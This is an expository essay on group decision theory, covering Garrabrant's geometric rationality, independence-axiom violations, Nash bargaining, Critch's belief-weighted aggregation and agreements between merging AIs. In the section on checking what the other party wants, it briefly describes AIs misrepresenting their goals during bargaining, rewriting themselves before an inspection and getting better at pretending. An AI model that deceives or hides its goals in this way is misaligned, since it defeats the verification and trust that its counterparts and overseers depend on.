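Two people can commit to fixed weights and still disagree with Harsanyi about what makes a group rational. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant 2022), a series of forum posts, describes a group that ranks lotteries by a product of its members' expected utilities. Garrabrant accepts that this ranking violates the independence axiom and concludes that a rational group doesn't have to satisfy it.

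### A geometric average over the members

Give each member a utility between 0 and 1 and a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Garrabrant calls a group geometrically rational if it always prefers the lottery with the higher geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For a lottery L and two members, that average is

V(L) = E₁(L)^ψ₁ × E₂(L)^ψ₂,

where E₁(L) and E₂(L) are the members' expected utilities. This is the Nash product with geometric weights and a fallback of zero. Nash used the product to find one bargain in one feasible set, whereas Garrabrant treats it as the group's lasting preference over every lottery it might face. A group with only one member maximizes that member's expected utility, so ordinary expected utility is a special case.

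Garrabrant interprets the weights as the probabilities of being each member, for someone who must choose for the group before learning which member they will be. A utilitarian takes the ordinary average of the members' expected utilities, and an egalitarian looks at the lowest. Both need a common unit of utility, which Garrabrant does not know how to supply. The geometric average needs only the probabilities and a zero point for each member, because it is scale-invariant like the Nash solution. Scale invariance also prevents members from getting almost everything just because their utilities are unusually large or small. For example, a utilitarian group would give almost everything to Sesame Street's Cookie Monster because he gets so much utility from each cookie, and an egalitarian group would give almost everything to Oscar the Grouch because he gets so little from anything.

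Such a group can prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes because it averages over chance separately for each member before combining the members' utilities. A 50% chance of a good result raises a member's expected utility before the group multiplies it by anyone else's. An expected-utility group combines the members' utilities within each outcome first and then averages over chance, so it can't value a lottery above all of its outcomes.

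Garrabrant finds the same pattern in gambling. Suppose you have $100, think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and can bet on either side at even odds. If the part of you that expects heads controls $60 and the part that expects tails controls $40, their bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. This is the Kelly bet, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. But a gambler can treat the logarithm of wealth as an ordinary utility and satisfy independence, so the case against the axiom must depend on fairness between members.

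### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Bob then hears of a job in California that they think he has an 80% chance of getting. California would be much better for Bob than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice, so they will go if he gets the offer. They also have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

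Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit the story. California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

When the couple can only choose between the two cities, going to Atlanta instead of Boston raises Alice's utility by half but lowers Bob's by two thirds. When they have an 80% chance of going to California, the same switch raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. Bob already expects to do well, so the couple chooses Atlanta, which Alice prefers, for the other 20% of cases.

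Mixing each city with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference. This violates independence, as the Nash ranking did in the earlier example with A′, B′ and C′. A couple with fixed weights would choose Atlanta if Alice's weight were more than twice Bob's and Boston if it were less, whatever the chance of California.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave someone paying for nothing. Suppose the couple plans to live in Boston if Bob doesn't get the job. A trader offers to switch them to the Atlanta plan for a penny, and they accept. A week later, Bob learns he didn't get the job. Boston now looks better than Atlanta, and the trader offers to switch them back for another penny. If they accept, they have paid two pennies to return to their original plan. If Bob had got the job, they would have paid one penny and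 moved to California anyway.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta because Bob does so well in the cases where he gets the job, and they keep counting those cases even after learning they are not in one. Garrabrant calls this being updateless. The couple would do the same even if they had never made a plan. Suppose Bob gets the job, they decide on California, and the employer's money disappears overnight. They can work out that they would have planned on Atlanta for this case, and go there.

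The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who behaves like this has to give up a premise that many people find natural. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, provides a plain-language summary, which Hammond approved. Applied to the couple, the argument has four steps:

1. Compare two decision trees. In one, the couple chooses between the Atlanta plan and the Boston plan now. In the other, they wait for the news and choose a city only if there is no offer. Both trees make the same two lotteries available.
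2. Hammond's consequentialism requires behaviour to lead to the same consequences in both trees. Since the couple chooses the Atlanta plan in one tree, they must choose Atlanta after bad news in the other.
3. Hammond's consistency requires people to treat the rest of a tree as they would treat the same decision on its own. If the couple chooses Atlanta after bad news, they must also choose it when California was never possible.
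4. But they choose Boston when California was never possible, so they violate one of the two premises.

The same reasoning works for any lotteries and probabilities, so the two premises together imply independence if they apply to every finite decision tree. If it is also true that small changes in the odds never cause abrupt changes in what is acceptable, they imply full expected-utility maximization.

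The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the alternative in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and then carries it out, without asking at each stage which remaining option looks best. A resolute couple satisfies the requirement in step 2 but rejects the one in step 3.

In *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), the forum writer Ihor uses this gap to argue that independence is optional, like Euclid's parallel postulate. The trader makes money only if the couple departs from its plan, so a couple that sticks to its plan is safe. (Ihor uses Hammond's terms differently, with "consequentialism" meaning looking only at what is still possible.) Ihor also cites a comment in which Garrabrant calls expected utility maximization "a mistake", because every argument for it assumes that people stop caring about possibilities they have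 ruled out.

This shows that a group can violate independence without losing money to the trader, but it does not give the group a reason to do so. Ihor looks for one in ergodicity economics, which evaluates a series of bets by its long-run growth rate. One reader replied that maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth would lead to the same bets and satisfy independence. Ihor disputes this for bets whose gains add up instead of compounding. Either way, the example does not support fairness, because it concerns only one person's wealth.

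### What a resolute couple has to accept

The couple could also foresee that they would change their minds and plan around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Ihor first described this as another way to avoid money pumps, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that people are usually said to be money-pumped if they knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. A sophisticated couple expect to choose Boston after bad news, so they would pay a lawyer now for a contract committing them to Atlanta. A resolute couple would choose Atlanta without paying for a contract. Ihor accepted the correction, which leaves resolute choice as the only defence.

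Thornley also raised a dilemma for resolute choice. When Alice and Bob leave for Atlanta, either they prefer Boston or they don't. If they do, they are acting against their own preferences. If they don't, their preferences have changed, and the story no longer shows that the original ones were harmless. Ihor answers that a resolute agent has preferences about whole plans, and these never change. Garrabrant could say the same about the couple. They would have chosen Boston if the two cities had been their only options from the start, but they weren't.

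This answer makes the couple's choice depend on when they make their plan. Suppose that before Bob's interview, the chance of moving to California was only 10%. The best plan is then to choose Boston if California falls through, whether this happens before or after the interview. After a successful interview, the chance rises to 80%, and the best plan is to choose Atlanta if California falls through. If Bob then fails to get the job, the couple goes to Boston if they planned before the interview, but to Atlanta if they planned after it.

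Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, makes this point against ex ante prioritarianism, a family of views that includes the Nash ranking and the earlier square-root rule. Sticking to a plan avoids the loss that the square-root rule caused when the group reapplied it at each choice, but Gustafsson finds every proposed starting point for the plan arbitrary. If each agent plans from the first choice it ever faced, agents who act at different times can again make everyone worse off. Planning from the beginning of time avoids that problem, but people who might never have existed have no clear expected wellbeing at that point.

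Gustafsson also objects that a resolute group may knowingly favour the better-off person once the uncertainty is over. Bob's case raises a similar worry, because he has just missed the job he wanted and now loses Boston as well. One of Garrabrant's readers thought it would be more natural to help whoever had the worse luck. Garrabrant's couple treats Bob's 80% chance as part of his share, although he got nothing from it. That is a recognizable idea of fairness, since people accept the results of fair lotteries. But anyone who thinks fairness concerns what people actually get will think Bob deserves Boston.

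### Redescribing the outcomes

Other readers tried to remove the violation by describing the outcomes more fully. Atlanta after a near miss with California is then a different outcome from Atlanta when California was never possible, and an expected-utility group can rank the cities differently in the two cases. Hammond's theorem allows this. Grilo explains that anything that ought to affect the decision belongs in the consequences, including regret and even the decision process. Ihor objects that if any difference in context can make a different outcome, no behaviour could violate independence, so nobody could use the axiom to criticize anyone.

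A composite agent has a further reason not to rely on redescribing the outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about where they live, not about near misses. For a small bonus, both would then exchange Boston without a near miss for Boston with one, or Atlanta with a near miss for Atlanta without one. But the group prefers Boston to Atlanta when there is no near miss, and Atlanta to Boston when there is one. If the bonuses are small enough, these four preferences form a cycle, so the group must either overrule its members or give up transitivity. Redescribing the outcomes therefore preserves Harsanyi's independence premise only by giving up his unanimity premise.

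The move works if the members themselves care about the history. One reader suggested that after the couple has agreed on Atlanta, the real alternative is "Boston with Alice upset". Alice's utility is lower for that outcome than for Boston without the upset, and a fixed-weight group can account for the difference. The couple may then go to Atlanta without violating anything, but only because a broken agreement would hurt Alice.

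### Preferences and compensation

Another objection is that the couple has a decision rule, not a preference. A committee may have good practical reasons to use an inefficient rule, for instance because its members would lie under a better one, but nobody has to call the results its preferences. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem shows that only weighted sums count as group preferences. Garrabrant responds by asking whether Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, and thinks individuals can sensibly treat their own conflicting aims the way the couple treats its members. The couple has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and the two sides dispute whether that is enough for a preference.

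The objection about compensation matters more in practice. Suppose Alice and Bob can exchange coins, each worth one unit of utility to either of them. If Bob doesn't get the job, they can move to Boston and Bob can pay Alice 1.5 coins. Her utility is then 3.5 and his is 1.5, so both do better than in Atlanta. Their expected utilities before the news arrives are also higher, at 2.3 for Alice and 8.3 for Bob, compared with 2.2 and 8.2 under the Atlanta plan.

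Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a constant rate should maximize the sum and compensate each other afterwards. In the example, Alice and Bob are assumed to be unable to do this, and Garrabrant made the decision a big one for that reason. The assumption is reasonable for a choice of home, but it limits where the argument applies. Bob might be able to make up part of Alice's loss with regular trips to Atlanta or a bigger share of the housework, and the better this compensation works, the less reason the couple has to give up Boston.

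### How much the behaviour differs from fixed weights

Once Alice and Bob have chosen a whole plan, they behave the same way as a couple with fixed weights. The Atlanta plan is efficient, and any efficient plan maximizes one weighted sum in every situation. If Alice's weight is between two and nine times Bob's, California has the largest sum when he gets the job and Atlanta has the largest sum when he doesn't. Weighting each person by the reciprocal of their expected gain makes Alice's weight about 3.7 times Bob's, which is within this range.

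If the chance of California is 10% instead, the ratio is 1.85 and the couple plans for Boston. Two geometrically rational couples with identical tastes can therefore choose different cities after the same bad news, because one had expected California and the other had not. In Harsanyi's group, the choice doesn't depend on how likely California was.

A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* made the related point that updateless agents can satisfy independence when they choose between policies, even if their separate actions seem to violate it. This is true of an updateless agent that maximizes expected utility, but Garrabrant's group violates independence even in its ranking of policies.

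### Who counts as a member

Garrabrant also applies the rule to a person who is two thirds devoted to saving the world and one third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five worlds, and an hour of work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If the gaming part counts as a single member that cares about total playing time, the best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three.

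Garrabrant thinks this exploits the gaming part. In world 5, knowing that you would have been playing in world 1 is no comfort. So Garrabrant divides the gaming part into five members, one for each world, and gives each a weight of 1/15. The best plan is now to do no work in world 1 and work half the time in world 2, two thirds in world 3, three quarters in world 4 and four fifths in world 5.

The original plan gives an hour of play the same linear weight in every world, while the revised plan gives it five times as much weight in world 5 as in world 1. Each of the five gaming members keeps a fixed weight, so the revised plan is efficient for them. But to someone who counts only one gaming part, the weight changes with the situation and the plan wastes both work and play. Whether a group's weights are fixed can therefore depend on how we count its members. Garrabrant also warns against dividing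 an agent too finely, because the agent could end up spreading its effort over everything and maximizing nothing.

A different problem arises when a member is itself a group. Suppose Ann and Bea form a geometrically rational pair with equal weights, and the pair bargains with Carl over 12 units of a good that all three value at a constant rate. Without an agreement, Ann and Bea get 2 units each and Carl gets nothing.

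| How they bargain | Ann and Bea, each | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| As three individuals | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| As a pair and Carl, with the product as the pair's score | 4.31 | 3.38 |
| As a pair and Carl, with the square root of the product as the pair's score | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The product and its square root rank every lottery the same way but lead to different Nash bargains. A Nash bargain needs utilities in which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and a ranking that violates independence doesn't provide them. The pair must therefore choose a score before it can bargain, and the choice affects how much it gets. Harsanyi's group doesn't have this problem because it has its own ordinary expected utility.

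### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT*, a forum post from November 2025, applies the Nash product to hypotheses about what people value. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the best policy by its initial probabilities and never revises them. In the post's example, a superintelligent machine follows UDT and has to learn human values. The machine gives equal chances to two hypotheses, that people value only rainbows and that they value only puppies, and it will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives the expected utility of three policies.

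| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

If people care only about the world they are in, the machine does best by finding out what they want. But if they also care about what the machine would have done in the other world, it does best on average by always making rainbows, even after learning that people value only puppies.

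The post proposes bargaining between the hypotheses. The fallback is what a machine that does update would do, which is to make puppies or rainbows, whichever people value. The machine maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In this example, any change that is better under one hypothesis is worse under the other, so the machine stays with the fallback. In other cases both could gain from a trade, for instance if puppies took fewer resources to make in the world where people value rainbows. The post also suggests using each hypothesis's probability as an exponent in the product, which makes the result depend less on how we divide up the hypotheses.

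Unlike Garrabrant's group, the machine satisfies the expected-utility axioms once it has chosen a policy. The policy is efficient, so it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, which the post calls a "fair prior". In the rainbow example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of about 53%. Under that prior, all three policies are equally good when people care about both worlds, so the bargain is still needed to choose among them.

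One critic thought that the machine should always make rainbows, since they are worth more and the hypotheses have no preference about which world they are in. The post's author agrees if the even odds mean that people want a mixture of rainbows and puppies. But if the odds represent ignorance about what people want, always making rainbows risks giving them nothing they value, which the machine could easily avoid.

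The proposal works badly when two hypotheses are exact opposites. No policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains is zero for every policy that leaves neither worse off than the fallback. The machine then has no reason to prefer a policy that helps all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which the author expects to be common with machine learning, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. The author suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but doesn't say how to choose that coalition.

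## Whether merging agents can agree on weights once and keep them

Two people who agree on weights before they know their options can both expect more than if they bargain over each set of options separately. But they get this benefit only if they keep the agreement when one of them would rather start again. Garrabrant's couple must also be able to keep an agreement, since that defence of fairness relies on sticking to a plan. People who can't commit will bargain afresh each time, and their weights will change with the options even if both would prefer fixed weights.

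### The temptation to reopen the deal

Suppose the two people facing sets A and B agreed in advance on weights of 2.02:1, and the coin has now landed. The table compares the agreed outcomes with those of a new Nash bargain with a fallback of (0, 0).

| Set | Advance agreement | New Nash bargain | Effect of reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.896, 0.444) | (0.707, 0.707) | Person 2 gains 0.263, person 1 loses 0.189 |
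| B | (0.558, 2.489) | (0.707, 2.121) | Person 1 gains 0.149, person 2 loses 0.368 |

Person 2 agreed to give up utility in A in exchange for more in B. If the coin lands on A, person 2 still has to make the concession but gets nothing in return. Person 1 is in the same position if the coin lands on B.

The unlucky person's power to change this depends on what happens if they refuse to cooperate. If the agreement is binding, a refusal changes nothing, so the fallback is the agreed outcome. Because that outcome is efficient within its set, no new deal is better for both, and the lucky person can turn down every proposal. If either person can walk away and leave both with nothing, the fallback is (0, 0) again, and the Nash solution gives the outcomes of the new bargain. Both can foresee this, so an unenforceable agreement is worth no more to them than separate bargains.

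Repeated dealings can replace enforcement. Suppose the two people face a new coin toss every month, and any attempt to reopen the deal ends it for good, and they bargain separately from then on. Person 2 gains 0.263 once by reopening the deal in A, then loses about 0.053 a month. Person 1 gains 0.149 once by reopening it in B, then loses about 0.020 a month. Person 2 will keep the agreement if they expect at least five more months of tosses, and person 1 if they expect at least seven and a half. This works only if they don't know which month will be the last. If they do know, the agreement fails in the last month, which removes the reason to keep it the month before, and so on back to the start.

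### Paperclips and staples

AIs might be able to remove the temptation by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies choosing between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing everything the other side knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company then has to make sure its managers serve its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to act for both.

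Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) illustrated a difficulty with two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its own product makes up at least 60% of the universe they can reach, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half of the universe each.

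Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge, and the merged AI would have a 90% chance of success making paperclips or an 88% chance making staples. With equal weights on the two goals, it would make paperclips and the staple AI would get nothing, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Weights of exactly 44:45 would make the merged AI indifferent between the goals, but it would still have no reason to prefer a coin toss to either of them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

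One reply is that the AIs can toss the coin before they build anything. They hand their resources to a process they both trust, which tosses a coin and then builds an AI that maximizes one of the two utility functions. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 44% chance. The new AI satisfies independence because the coin was tossed before it existed. The coin can also be biased. Suppose a merged AI would be certain to achieve whichever goal it pursued, while a war would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance and the staple AI a 20% chance. The Nash solution is then a coin that gives paperclips a 70% chance and staples a 30% chance.

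The staple AI refuses equal weights only because it already knows that paperclips are easier. If neither AI knew which goal would be easier, both could accept equal weights, and their uncertainty would serve the same purpose as the coin.

### Can the parties build such an agent?

Tossing a coin creates a new problem, because the loser gains nothing by honouring the result. This was one argument for coalitional agency, a proposal that AI researchers debated on an online forum in 2025. The proposal treats an agent as a group of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made up of smaller subagents.

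The proposal's main example involves Alice and Bob, who both value cake at a constant rate. As in the earlier case where they divided a kilogram of some good, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will either give one of them all the cake or be indifferent to who gets it. If it is indifferent, the slightest inconvenience could lead it to give everything to one of them. The proposal treats this as a sign of a deeper flaw, which is that the merged agent doesn't protect Alice's and Bob's interests separately. This is risky if they couldn't foresee every choice the agent would face.

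Critics replied that people who really value cake at a constant rate should be happy with a weighted sum. Suppose half of all bags of flour make 12 slices for Alice or 10 for Bob, and the other half make 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob. If Alice and Bob split every bag equally, each gets 5.5 slices per bag on average. An agent that weights them equally gives each bag to whoever gets more slices from it, so each gets 6 on average.

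Another reply argued that two merging AIs would want an outcome on the Pareto frontier, so they should build an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that make that outcome optimal. Where the frontier is straight, they can toss a coin to decide which agent to build.

The proposal's defence was that the parties often can't build such an agent without giving one of them too much power. In a marriage, one spouse could efficiently make every decision if they gave proper weight to the other's interests. But the other spouse couldn't make sure of this, and so would refuse. Couples usually share power instead, even though their separate decisions sometimes conflict. People also accept some waste in a democracy because they trust it more than they would trust a dictator.

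On this view, the parties should bargain over a procedure that gives each of them a reason to follow it honestly. For example, one person can cut a cake and let the other choose a piece. The parties could also vote, or each take charge of one type of decision. A procedure also covers choices nobody foresaw, whereas a complete plan would have to list them all.

This safety can leave both people worse off. Suppose person 1 chooses their own best option in set A and person 2 does the same in set B. The outcomes are (1, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, so they expect (0.5, 1.5). Neither has to trust the other to make a concession, but both would do better with weights of 1:1 in both sets, which give (0.51, 1.78). Lack of trust is therefore a reason to accept some waste, but it doesn't suggest that an ideal merged agent's weights would change.

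### Checking what the other party wants

AIs may have ways of building trust that spouses lack. Tim Freeman first suggested a method in which two AIs jointly supervise the construction of a new one and check that it runs the code they agreed on. They then give it all their resources and shut down, so neither has to rely on the other to keep its promises.

The method works best for AIs that can write down what they want. If an AI's goals are spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret, there may be no utility function to copy into the new code. Even if the AIs can inspect each other's code, they have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences when they bargain over the weights. In the earlier pie problem, person 2 gets 29% of the pie under the Nash solution, but would get 50% if person 1 could be persuaded that person 2's utility equals person 2's share. An AI could also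 rewrite itself before the inspection to make the false claim true.

Supporters of merging replied that AIs could agree to investigate each other's original goals, for instance by studying each other's training records. A superintelligent AI might also have a good idea of what the other wanted. Sceptics doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI could put as much effort into hiding its goals as the other put into discovering them. Its past behaviour might not settle the matter, since a change in behaviour could be sincere or could mean that the AI had become better at pretending. AIs might solve this by developing a way to open their internal workings to each other at the same time. Those that could prove their honesty would then get better deals.

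If merging becomes easy only for agents with simple, explicit goals, it could also harm everyone else. Other agents, including humans, might feel pressure to simplify their goals before they properly understand what they value, so that they can join a powerful coalition. Companies already merge more easily than countries do, partly because shareholder value gives them a fairly simple goal.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

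Even if the parties can enforce an agreement perfectly, they shouldn't always keep the weights constant. Harsanyi assumed that everyone used the same probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what efficiency requires when people's probabilities differ. In his model, two players build a machine that will observe and decide on their behalf. Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree. They want a policy that is efficient when each player judges it by their own beliefs before the machine starts.

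A policy is efficient in this sense when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any series of observations h, the machine maximizes

w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h].

Here Pᵢ(h) is the probability that player i would have given those observations in advance, given what the machine did. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h] is player i's expected utility after the observations, according to player i's own beliefs. The ratio of the weights after the observations is therefore

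(w₁/w₂) × P₁(h)/P₂(h).

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice thinks that each day has an 80% chance of rain, regardless of the weather on other days, while Bob thinks the chance is 50%.

| Weather so far | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's weight : Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rainy day | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 : 1 |
| Three rainy days | 0.512 | 0.125 | 4.1 : 1 |
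| Three rainy days, then four dry ones | 0.0008 | 0.0078 | 1 : 9.5 |

People use the same arithmetic to update the probabilities of two hypotheses, but here it changes how much each player's goals matter. After three rainy days, the machine does more to give Alice what she wants, even in matters unrelated to the weather.

Critch explains the reason with an example of a robot dividing a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27. If the weights are fixed and roughly equal, the robot splits the cake in half and each gets 20. The robot gives one person the whole cake only if that person's weight is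 at least twice the other's. But if the weights stay that unequal whatever the robot sees, the person with the lower weight can expect at most 20. The update rule avoids this by changing equal starting weights to 9:1 in Alice's favour if the cake looks red and 1:9 if it looks green.

The following year, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a simple agent that moved around a grid on behalf of two people. The first person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then, the second person's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting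 value. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first person had thought this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero. Desai and colleagues note that people who expect little more from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation.

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he did not mean the theorem as a recommendation. An efficient machine settles a small bet between its owners at every step, and an owner with poor information can keep losing these bets until they have almost no influence. That owner may have agreed to cooperate only because they were wrong about what would happen. Critch described this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and hoped people would find ways to share information before handing over control.

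These weights change depending on whose predictions were better, whereas the Nash weights change depending on what the players can get. If the players have the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, and the weights stay fixed even when the options change.

The two kinds of change can coincide. Suppose either set A or set B will occur, and person 1 gives B a 50% chance while person 2 gives it 25%. Under Critch's rule, person 1's relative weight doubles if B occurs and falls by a third if A occurs. Starting weights of 1.5:1 become 3:1 in B and 1:1 in A. These are the weights of separate Nash bargains, so those bargains are efficient given these beliefs. If the two people swapped beliefs, an efficient agreement would give person 1 less relative weight in B than in A, but Nash bargainers would still use 3:1 in B and 1:1 in A. Parties with different beliefs can still make one lasting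 agreement, but it has to fix the starting weights and the update rule instead of a single ratio.

### Cooperators who cannot negotiate

Some agents may need common weights but be unable to discuss them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they cannot affect one another. If they reason similarly, an agent's decision to help the others is some evidence that they are deciding to help it. The agents waste utility if they use different weights, as in the earlier example where Alice and Bob each produced utility for the other. The paper proves this for any number of agents, provided that the frontiers are smooth and each agent's utility is the sum of what the agents separately produce for it.

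Nobody can propose a ratio and wait for an answer, so each agent has to guess which ratio the others will choose. The paper suggests looking for a solution that similar agents would probably discover independently. It favours the Nash solution, which follows from simple axioms and also from several models of haggling. Each agent could then act in its own part of the universe using the weights that support the whole group's Nash outcome. The agents would need to apply the bargaining solution only once, to choose the weights.

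The model assumes that agents can commit themselves in this way, or that they never learn enough about their own situation to want different terms. It is also hard to define what would happen without a deal in this model, since there are no negotiations to break down. Agents with nobody to renegotiate with may still have a reason to leave, because a smaller group can sometimes do better by cooperating only among themselves, even when the whole group uses the Nash solution. If agents outside such a group would respond by pursuing only their own goals, then in some cases every possible compromise gives some group a reason to leave.

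### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) asks whether countries and individuals should make lasting agreements before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. Waiting to learn more, as many people would prefer, can make some agreements impossible, just as people can't insure a house after it has burned down.

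In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so an increase from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as one from 100 to 1,000. Each side therefore values the gamble the same as 100 guaranteed units, while an agreement to share equally would give it 5,000. Unlike the bets in Critch's theory, this agreement doesn't require the two sides to disagree about the odds.

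Suppose the two sides wait for news that will move the odds to 75:25 in favour of one side, and then use the Nash solution with the race as the fallback. The leading side gets about 7,360 units and the other about 2,640. Before the news arrives, an even chance of these two shares is only as good to each side as about 4,400 guaranteed units, so both should prefer to agree on equal shares immediately. If they wait until the race is over, the winner has no reason to share at all.

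The winner may also want to break an earlier agreement, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought suggests the two sides could keep their power balanced as they grow, so that each could punish small violations before the other became too strong. This is the same idea as the monthly coin toss, and it fails if one side can secretly make a decisive advance. The two countries could also install AI systems that enforced the agreement even against the government that built them, or jointly create an armed enforcer run by AI. They would have to trust these systems before anyone had much experience with them. Forethought is unsure whether such an agreement is feasible but is more hopeful than not.

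A more modest agreement could set the weights for a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But the new terms will depend on who is stronger at the time of the review, so the parties lose some of the insurance a permanent agreement would give them. They may also compete to be in the best position when the old terms expire.

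Individuals could make similar agreements. Someone who cares almost equally about every extra unit of wealth could guarantee a more cautious person a minimum, in exchange for most of that person's share of any vast new resources. Courts could enforce this if both sides put up money they already had, but might not enforce a promise to hand over income from a source that didn't exist yet.

The main argument for waiting is that people may make bad agreements because they misunderstand the terms. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel the agreement if it found that someone had seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could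 have known at the time. Losing a fair bet doesn't show that accepting it was a mistake, so this rule would have to exclude complaints about bad luck. Otherwise, anyone who lost a bet could use it to reopen the deal.

### When one agreement can last

An agreement on weights can allow changes that everyone prefers, because these don't threaten anyone's confidence in the original deal. The danger is that one party could force a change on another.

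Options that nobody foresaw are the hardest case. Suppose the two people with weights of 2.02:1 face a set like B, but in which person 2 can get up to 30. The agreed weights give person 1 only 0.07 and person 2 about 29.9. If they had expected sets like this, person 1 would have insisted on a higher weight. They could protect against such surprises by guaranteeing each person a minimum. If person 1 must get at least 0.5, person 2 still gets about 26, and the weights supporting the outcome rise to about 17:1. The guarantee loses some expected utility, but little if such sets are rare enough. It also gives person 1 less reason to break the whole agreement. Because they agree on the minimum beforehand, neither can use it as an excuse to bargain again whenever they lose the coin toss.

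One lasting set of weights is most realistic for parties who can agree before they know whom the options will favour, and who understand each other's preferences well enough to bargain honestly. They also need either a reliable way to enforce the agreement or enough future dealings that they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. If their beliefs differ, they should decide in advance how new evidence will change the weights. A couple who trust each other and expect many years together may come close to meeting these conditions. Two AIs that could verify each other's goals and jointly build a successor would not need a long future together, since neither would remain as a separate party that could reopen the deal. Rival states that can't inspect each other's plans or bind themselves may have to settle for shorter agreements and set new weights each time they negotiate.
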